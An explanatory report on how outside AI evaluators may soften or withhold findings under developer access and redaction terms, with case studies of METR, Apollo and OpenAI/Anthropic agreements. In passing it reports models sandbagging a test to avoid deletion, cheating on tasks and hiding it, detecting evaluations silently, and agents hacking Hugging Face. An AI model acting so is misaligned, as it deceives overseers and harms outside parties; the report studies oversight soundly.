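# Detecting softened or withheld findings in AI evaluator reports

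## Who tests frontier AI models, and who controls what they publish

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build them and do much of the safety testing themselves. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. They also let some outside organisations run tests or check the company's reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this outside work is meant to confirm or add to the evidence for a developer's safety claims and to protect against blind spots.

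An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests frontier AI models. Most evaluators a reader will encounter are access-dependent: they need models, data or premises that the developer can refuse next time, which gives them a reason to keep the developer content. They might state a finding more weakly than they would if future access were not at stake (softening), or leave it out altogether (withholding). An unaffiliated tester has no agreement with the developer and uses only what the public can use. Whether an outsider could notice softening or withholding depends first on what evaluators need from developers and what their agreements let them publish.

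### The evaluators and their funding

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) probably has the longest public record of such work. It is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These relationships are long-running. For example, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes seven pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring systems between October 2025 and November 2026.

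METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it declines donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill for the use of their models, so free tokens amount to free computing. This saves METR money, since agent tests can run for a long time and evaluators repeat them often. But METR also announced commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. It could presumably pay for a good deal of computing if a company stopped providing it for free, but donations cannot buy it access to an unreleased model.

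Several other organisations do related work. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or covertly work against their developers. Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems even if they have harmful aims. In 2026, one of its employees and a METR employee spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, and with Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture.

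Governments also run evaluators. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers to a safety questionnaire, OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (the UK one is now the AI Security Institute) alongside METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs. It had given outside assessors early saved versions (checkpoints) of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Public funding frees an institute from commercial ties, but the institute still needs the developer's cooperation. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, it used malicious queries supplied by OpenAI and found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all of them. OpenAI itself described that result in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), so unwelcome findings are published at least some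 of the time.

### What only the developer can supply

A member of the public can send prompts to a released model and read the answers. Evaluators want access before release, and they want the raw reasoning traces, which are the working notes a model writes on its way to an answer. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a situation where the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. It would have passed on its answers alone, but in the traces Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples from that condition and none of the comparison samples. A model that suspects a test may behave well because of it, so the high scores are weaker evidence that GPT-5.5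 does not sandbag. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo use such traces in evaluations since GPT-5.

To answer questions about a whole company, evaluators need access to more than a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw traces. A later METR study asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

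Evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which run on systems the developers control. Each agreement covers a particular model, training run or period. Within months the developer has a newer model, the old access has lost much of its value, and the evaluator has to ask again. The developer can then decline or choose another evaluator without breaking a promise or giving a reason. Even if nobody makes a threat, the evaluator's staff can work out that a harsh report might make the next request harder.

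In the forum post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR staff wrote that whether the organization went on to conduct third-party evaluations would depend partly on whether frontier companies were keen to work with it and would give it the necessary access.

Developers also have some reasons not to punish an evaluator for a critical report. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims benefits from being associated with a respected evaluator, and one that dropped METR after a critical report would face awkward questions. METR also works with five companies, so no single refusal would end its work. These reasons probably discourage outright retaliation. They do less to discourage quieter responses, such as a narrower brief next time or a slower reply, which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from ordinary business.

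### The terms that govern publication

Four kinds of contract term affect what the public learns. The most direct is the nondisclosure agreement, in which the evaluator promises to keep what it learns secret. METR did all of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under such agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings, and METR's staff asked readers not to call the work an audit. This secrecy also limits who inside an evaluator could notice an omission. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, including which developer made it, and that they discuss it by codename.

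Publication review is the developer's right to read a report before release and to request or require changes. The evaluator has the final say if the developer can only request changes, but the developer controls the text if it can require them or if the report needs its approval.

Redaction removes specific content from the public version of a report at the developer's demand, usually to protect intellectual property or public safety. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety, and broadly accepted them. Some evaluators also negotiate the right to tell readers how redactions affected a report. METR's study of the four companies opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR says that, apart from the places marked in the text, no redacted information was important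 to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR has publicly committed to a claim that could later be shown to be false.

A scope limit is an agreed restriction on the questions, dates, models or data an evaluator may examine. The same study covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Many scope limits are innocent, since every study needs boundaries. But they apply before the evaluator has found anything, so they leave no redactions in the report, and a reader has to ask what was excluded and who decided that.

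### The promises of September 2026 and the talks behind them

In September 2026 the two leading American developers made more ambitious pledges. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September, and the company spoke of "editorial independence" for assessors. Both developers have also cited commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

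On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private negotiations, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies said they worried that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

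*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the accounts of two anonymous sources, who said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. The pledges were only weeks old at that point. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The evidence for the harder demands is therefore two people's descriptions of negotiating positions, and the companies may not have ended up with the terms they asked for.

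Both companies replied on the record. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. Anthropic must read and approve reports from firms new to the work before publication, until those firms know its models better. This is practical because a newcomer may misread a result or fail to recognise a secret, but it also gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators with the least standing to object. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

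In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying the firm, according to an earlier report in Stan's outlet, The Next Web, and said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. METR takes no such payment, but both organisations need Anthropic's consent to continue.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also expects evaluators, among other things,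 to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement fairly well. The operational requirement is harder to reconcile with the access arrangement, under which six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

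Under the terms EconoTimes reports, METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. Those terms also let Anthropic require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information that the parties have defined in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category.

Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. This is fair with respect to their conclusions, but protection for the supporting evidence depends on how Anthropic interprets its own categories, and the reported terms mention no outside party to review that interpretation.

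The first large test came on 5 November, when METR published the study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. The report opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them.

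This summary describes a broader right than the October terms do, because it says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" without mentioning categories. METR's staff started work on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so the study may have run under an older agreement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right, and added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

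Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. But a study of how fast a company is progressing will draw on much of the same information that a competitor would want. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, and that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

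The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. An evaluator can defensibly describe ambiguous evidence in many ways, whereas understating clear evidence would be a definite error. Only someone who has seen the evidence can tell whether the evaluator chose a milder description. Nothing in the public record suggests that METR did so here, but readers cannot check.

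The UK Parliament has not obtained the unredacted report so far either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, declining to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because the material was highly commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

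### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own first phase on 16 November, with agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the announcement at length, welcomes the choice of partners. It also argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman had promised, because access that OpenAI selects for each project is not employee-level access.

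Apollo disclosed its terms in the most detail. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether the safeguards would catch them. Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, even where it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how much they limit readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

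Another clause bars Apollo from publishing information that rests on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because an employee speaking casually may be wrong. But an embedded team is also likely to hear things from staff that no document records, and OpenAI can keep these out of print by declining to confirm them. If it does, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In principle, this shows readers where information is missing, which ordinary publication review does not. It will help only if Apollo is willing to disclose refusals by a company whose cooperation it needs for the rest of the four months and probably afterwards.

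METR's agreement with OpenAI illustrates the scope limit. In the first phase, METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the developers intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the selected run and the agreed access, resources and safety arrangements. This assessment would therefore miss problems that arise only in smaller runs. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

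Goodfire will have a different role, analysing the inside of models to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the results to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses, a looser commitment than Apollo's two reports. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire is not simply eager to please OpenAI.

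The best public guide to what OpenAI may remove from reports by Goodfire, METR and Transluce is the general position it gave Reuters. OpenAI said that it can take out secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose large cuts. OpenAI and an evaluator could disagree about what counts as "large", since deleting one sentence can matter more than deleting ten pages.

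Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and other critics objected to the restrictions on access. Experts cited by Reuters complained more broadly that, without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how others examine them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, had already brought doubts about the field's independence to a general audience.

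Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing companies is an obvious target. That risk is a good reason to control how evaluators store information and whom they tell, but a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide what counts as secret once a report is ready, as Anthropic's October terms do. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

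## What counts as a softened or withheld finding

Contracts determine what an evaluator may publish, but an evaluator can also write less than its contract allows. Whether a finding is softened or withheld depends on what the same evaluator would have written from the same evidence if future access had not been at stake. A softened finding is one the evaluator would have stated more strongly in that case, and a withheld finding is one it left out but would have included.

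The definition is counterfactual, meaning it depends on what would have happened in different circumstances. In political philosophy, *Self-Censorship for Democrats* (Festenstein, 2018) defines self-censorship in a similar way. People self-censor when they withhold something we would otherwise expect them to say, a power relationship explains their silence, and they still bear some responsibility for it. A developer has this kind of power over an evaluator because it controls the evaluator's access.

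### Why each part of the definition is needed

The comparison has to be with the same evaluator because organisations differ in how cautious they usually are. One may call a result alarming while another reports only the number, and the difference may just be house style.

The evidence has to stay the same because an evaluator cannot withhold what it never found. Accounting researchers make a related distinction. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a 1981 definition by DeAngelo, in which audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it:

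P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Withholding lowers only the share of found problems that an evaluator reports. An outsider usually sees only the problems made public, and their number also depends on how many the evaluator found. An evaluator that finds 90% of problems and reports half of those makes 45% of problems public, and so does one that finds half and reports 90% of those, though only the first is withholding much.

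The comparison changes only the evaluator's future access, not its worries about misuse, its legal duties or its opinions about what readers will misunderstand. METR (2025) gave an example of the last, from a study in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers. METR suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other workflows or later models, and considered emphasising a more robust result, that the programmers had overestimated how much AI sped them up. It instead put the slowdown in the title of the main graph, because the effect was real and measured. Emphasising the other result would not have been softening in the sense used here, because METR's reasons for hesitating had nothing to do with access.

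This makes the definition fairly narrow. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators may soften findings because they depend on the developer for future work, but also because they have grown close to its staff, hope for a job there or fear legal liability. A finding softened in the hope of a job misleads readers as badly as one softened to secure future work. Guaranteed access would not prevent this, but requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed might.

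The criterion is whether the evaluator believed, rightly or wrongly, that its access was at stake. *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?* (Elford, 2026) gives the example of a student who keeps quiet because they have good reason to think that professors mark down certain political opinions, although the professors do not. An evaluator could similarly tone down a report for fear of losing access, even if the developer would not have minded the findings. A developer's record of never punishing anyone therefore does not show that its evaluators write freely.

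Some evaluators may come to share the developer's view. Elford contrasts a woman who hides her atheism to avoid disapproval with a man who has absorbed the hostile message and now believes it. After a year in a developer's offices, an evaluator might sincerely think that cheating on tests is a minor quirk. It would write the same mild report even if its access were guaranteed permanently, so by this definition it has not softened its findings. Charnock and colleagues treat such familiarity as a separate risk and suggest rotating evaluators between reviews. Little is known about how common it is, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when, why and how evaluators can be swayed.

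### Explanations that look the same from outside

A mild or missing finding can be a sign of self-censorship, but there are several other explanations.

Reporting honest uncertainty does not count as softening a finding. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a task takes a human if the model completes it half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. Treating those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and treating them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement, and readers can see why from the figures. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review changed neither its conclusions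 nor its tone. An evaluator with no concern about losing access would have had the same problem with the data.

An evaluator can also simply make a mistake. Many evaluators use a language model to grade another model's answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI bodies, warns that these judges can make systematic errors. If the judge misses some of the cheating, the report understates the problem even though the evaluator withheld nothing.

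Evaluators also remove hazardous details. The same guide advises them to withhold datasets with safety-critical contents, attack methods that would help malicious actors, and test questions that might end up in the training data of later models. An evaluator with no stake in keeping access to a developer's models would do this too. But the hazard mostly justifies withholding methods, since it is usually safe to report that testers got past a safeguard without explaining how. Proprietary details are similar, except that the developer generally decides what counts as proprietary.

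An evaluator may have no finding to report on a question outside the review's scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude certain non-public evidence, so readers at least know that the question is still open.

A developer may also impose a change. If the contract lets the developer require a deletion, the evaluator must comply whether or not it wants to work with that developer again, so concern for future access does not explain the deletion. Charnock and colleagues describe an extreme version, an exit clause that lets the developer block all the findings and leaves only the purpose and dates of the assessment public. An evaluator that could refuse a request for weaker wording, but agrees in order to protect the relationship, has softened the finding,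 though this is not self-censorship because the change was requested.

An evaluator self-censors when it softens or withholds a finding without being asked to. Elford uses the term only for voluntary silence and argues that silence is not voluntary when it comes from a reasonable fear of ruining one's career. On that view, a small evaluator that depends on one developer to stay open might not be self-censoring. The distinction affects how much blame the evaluator deserves, but readers lose the same information either way, so this report uses the term for both cases.

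Finally, a candid evaluator can write a report that is too reassuring if the tested model misled them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo in which the o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and deliberately submitted a failing score. O'Brien also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The problem seems to be growing. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake.

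### One finding, rewritten

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hard programming tasks and finds that it cheated in 16 of them. As in METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. A full statement of the finding would include a confidence interval. The AAIMES Network guide gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation gives about 10% to 24% for the cheating rate. This interval reflects uncertainty about how often the model would cheat on similar tasks, not about whether it cheated in the 16 cases the evaluator saw.

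The table shows six ways in which the finding could shrink or disappear.

| Version | What the public report contains | A possible innocent reason | If the reason was future access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "We cannot rule out that the model sometimes cheats." | The evaluator doubts that the 16 cases were really cheating | Softening |
| Moved to an appendix | The full result on page 60, and nothing in the summary | Other results mattered more | Softening |
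| Averaged | "The model cheated in 4% of tasks." | The evaluator always reports one figure for all its tasks | Softening |
| Paraphrased | "The model found some unexpected solutions." | Careless writing | Softening |
| Dropped | Nothing about cheating | The evaluator found a fault in the test | Withholding |
| Never tested | Results for easy tasks only | Too little time | Neither |

An outsider cannot classify any of these versions from the text alone, because the definition depends on the evaluator's motive. But some are more suspicious than others. It is hard to see why an evaluator that had confirmed 16 cases would say it "cannot rule out" cheating. The paraphrase is also hard to excuse, since it turns a fault into something close to a compliment without hedging. The appendix and the average are much more ambiguous, because every summary leaves things out and many evaluators routinely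 combine their tasks. A dropped finding is also ambiguous if the report gives no sign that the test took place.

Averaging also loses information. Suppose the evaluator added 300 easy tasks on which the model never cheated, so that the total is 16 in 400, or 4%. Cheating on 4 hard tasks and 12 easy ones would give the same total, so readers can't recover the 16% rate on hard tasks without the breakdown, and outsiders may have nowhere else to find it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of public evaluation records, found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Most records also gave little context beyond the score. A reader of the appendix version can still find the full result on page 60, though many readers will never get that far.

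The definition doesn't cover tests that an evaluator chose not to run. An evaluator might skip the hard tasks because it guesses that the results would annoy the developer. It would then have no finding to withhold, but its readers would learn less than they would from any of the softened versions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, lists both selective testing and selective disclosure as problems in the reporting of evaluations. Developers may also be selective about testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that, where assessments happen case by case, developers may be more willing to commission them when they expect good results. A wider definition could include tests that the evaluator would have run if its access were secure. But no evaluator has time for every worthwhile test, and an outsider would have to guess which tests the evaluator would have run as well as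 what it left out of the report.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the developer requires the evaluator to black out the number, so that the evaluator can report only that the model cheated in an undisclosed number of the 100 hard tasks. This redaction is not softening if the contract gave the evaluator no choice, but it may be if the evaluator could have objected and accepted it to please the developer. Charnock and colleagues discuss rules that, like Apollo's terms with OpenAI, would not allow redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under such rules the evaluator would have good grounds to object here, since a cheating rate reveals little about how the developer built the model. Readers can see that something is missing but don't know whether the model cheated in 16 tasks or 60. If the evaluator lists the kinds of material removed, as Sato of METR did for its GPT-5 report, readers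 learn more about what is missing but still don't have the number.

In another case, the evaluator suspects that the model tried to hide its cheating in two of the 16 tasks. The signs are ambiguous and the claim would embarrass the developer, so the evaluator drops it. This is withholding if the evaluator would have published the claim with a caveat had it not been embarrassing, but not if the evaluator would have dropped it for weak evidence alone, even if it was relieved to do so. Elford reports a distinction by the philosopher J. P. Messina between self-censorship, which comes from fear of personal cost, and self-restraint, which comes from an authentic judgment that the words are not apt. Both motives are present here, and the evaluator may not know which one decided the matter. A useful check is to ask whether it would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered the developer.

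Either way, readers lose a lead that another tester could have followed up. The evaluator could instead say that it saw two possible cases that it could not confirm or rule out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends treating insufficient evidence as a valid finding. Its main reason is to stop companies from passing by withholding information from evaluators, but the same practice would help here.

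The last case is an edit that improves accuracy and also suits the developer. The developer reads a draft and points out that the instructions for four of the tasks permitted the shortcut. The evaluator checks, agrees and changes the count from 16 to 12. This is not softening, because the evaluator would have made the same correction even if its access had not been at stake. Such reviews are normal and can have clear limits. UMass Chan Medical School, which runs an assessment programme for medical AI, lets applicants check a draft for factual accuracy but does not let them change the evaluation criteria or control the clinical ratings.

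Even so, a developer has much more reason to point out the four cases that the evaluator wrongly counted as cheating than to mention four that the evaluator missed. The final figure can therefore be too low even if each correction is right. Readers who see only the 12 do not learn that the number changed or who prompted the change. Evaluators can let readers judge the edit for themselves by publishing both versions and explaining the differences, as METR (2026) did with its review of the Anthropic risk report.

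## What evaluators have disclosed about edits, redactions and restraint

METR has supplied most of the public evidence about how developers influence evaluators' reports, mainly in notes and footnotes to its own work. Since August 2025, it has disclosed who could review a report before publication, what it removed as a result, and whether its conclusions changed. In May and August 2026, it also said that its need for good relations with developers had affected some of its decisions.

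### Reports that needed OpenAI's approval

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval. In a forum discussion, Sato listed what METR had removed: some details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

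The checklist is probably the most important item. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR relied on similar assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results. METR published a summary of these statements, said it had not verified them, and assumed they were true. If the GPT-5 checklist served the same purpose, METR's conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's word, and the exact wording would help readers judge how much OpenAI had promised. For example, a statement that no known evidence directly contradicts a result doesn't rule out evidence that casts doubt on it. Removing such details can therefore make a conclusion harder for others to check, even if the conclusion stays the same.

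A more revealing edit came in October 2025, in METR's review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download this model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Before releasing it, OpenAI had trained it towards dangerous abilities to see how far a malicious user could get. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, calling six highly urgent. In one of the six, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classing a model's abilities as "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy.

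When METR discussed OpenAI's response to that recommendation, it originally pointed out differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed it, described the edit in a footnote and said that its conclusions and takeaways had not changed.

The edit concerned the only urgent recommendation that METR considered partly rather than fully addressed. The missing comparison might have shown that OpenAI had dropped or weakened a threshold, or it might have shown something trivial. Readers can't tell which, but they know what the passage was about and why it was removed. OpenAI had to approve the post, so it could presumably have insisted on the removal, which makes this a redaction rather than softening. METR also kept its criticism that OpenAI had not shared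 the "internal pre-registered thresholds" it said it had. METR counted eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, one fewer than OpenAI had counted.

The approval requirement that METR had presented as an exception in August 2025 became normal for its work with OpenAI. It applied again to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, to GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explained that the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and intellectual property but would not approve conclusions about safety. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR said the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such an understanding is least dependable when the findings are bad, because the developer then has the most reason to use its legal rights.

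The GPT-5.6 Sol report included unflattering findings. METR had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and it also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour. It described these findings as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch more dangerous problems, since the faults were fairly overt and OpenAI had found and reported them. This description is weak evidence that METR softened its findings to please OpenAI, because METR gave its reasoning and added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. That standard is awkward for a developer that hopes to present better behaviour as progress.

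### Restraint in the study of four companies

METR negotiated more freedom for the *Frontier Risk Report*, its May 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which none of them could veto. They received a courtesy draft a week before planned publication. METR says it made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

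METR explained in a note why the arrangement still fell short of robust accountability. Any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they would not have learned about a fifth that joined, disliked its private report and left. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the option to leave could still have influenced METR, since it was drafting private reports for companies that could withdraw their information.

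METR also explained how it had applied its redaction summary statement. It marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a subjective judgment call. The companies removed a number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark the gaps. The statement at the head of the report therefore means only that METR flagged any missing material it considered important to its conclusions, though a reader could take it to mean that little of interest was missing.

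Near the end of the note, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships had affected the study's design, including the silent exit option, and smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

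One reader, commenting under METR's summary, took this to mean that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, and wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This goes somewhat beyond what METR admitted. METR said it dropped the claims because they were both poorly supported and beside the point, and an evaluator with guaranteed access might have done the same. But METR mentioned these omissions while explaining how relationships had affected its work, which suggests that it held unflattering claims to a higher standard than harmless ones. METR did not disclose in the note how many claims it dropped, which companies they concerned, or whether it also cut weak claims that flattered someone.

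The missing comparisons are closer to a clear case of withholding. METR had tested the best internal models of all four companies and collected information on how each monitored its agents. Regulators deciding whom to inspect would want to know which company did worst. METR's note gives no reason based on accuracy for not comparing the companies, although there may be one, since they may not have supplied equally good information and a ranking could have been unfair. The companies might also have refused to take part if they were going to be ranked. The public would then have had no report at all, so METR's restraint was probably justified. It would still count as withholding, but only if METR had reached comparative findings and left them out to keep the companies participating.

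### The Hugging Face investigation

METR made its most specific admission in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI paid no fee but gave METR free credits for running its models, and METR used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

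The agreement let METR describe the scope and terms at a high level. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and the two sides worked out how to describe the removals. OpenAI therefore had a say in both what was removed and how readers were told about it. METR's summary statement was intended to alert readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it, but METR reported no such case.

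Some of the removals are easy to see. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim snippets from the agents' reasoning traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. This is good practice because it lets a reader tell the agent's words from METR's. But the paraphrases, even if accurate, would give a reader a milder impression of how excited or determined the agents were. One verbatim snippet, from an agent that has just discovered the others, begins "OH MY GOD!", while in one paraphrase an agent flatly observes that a discovery is important.

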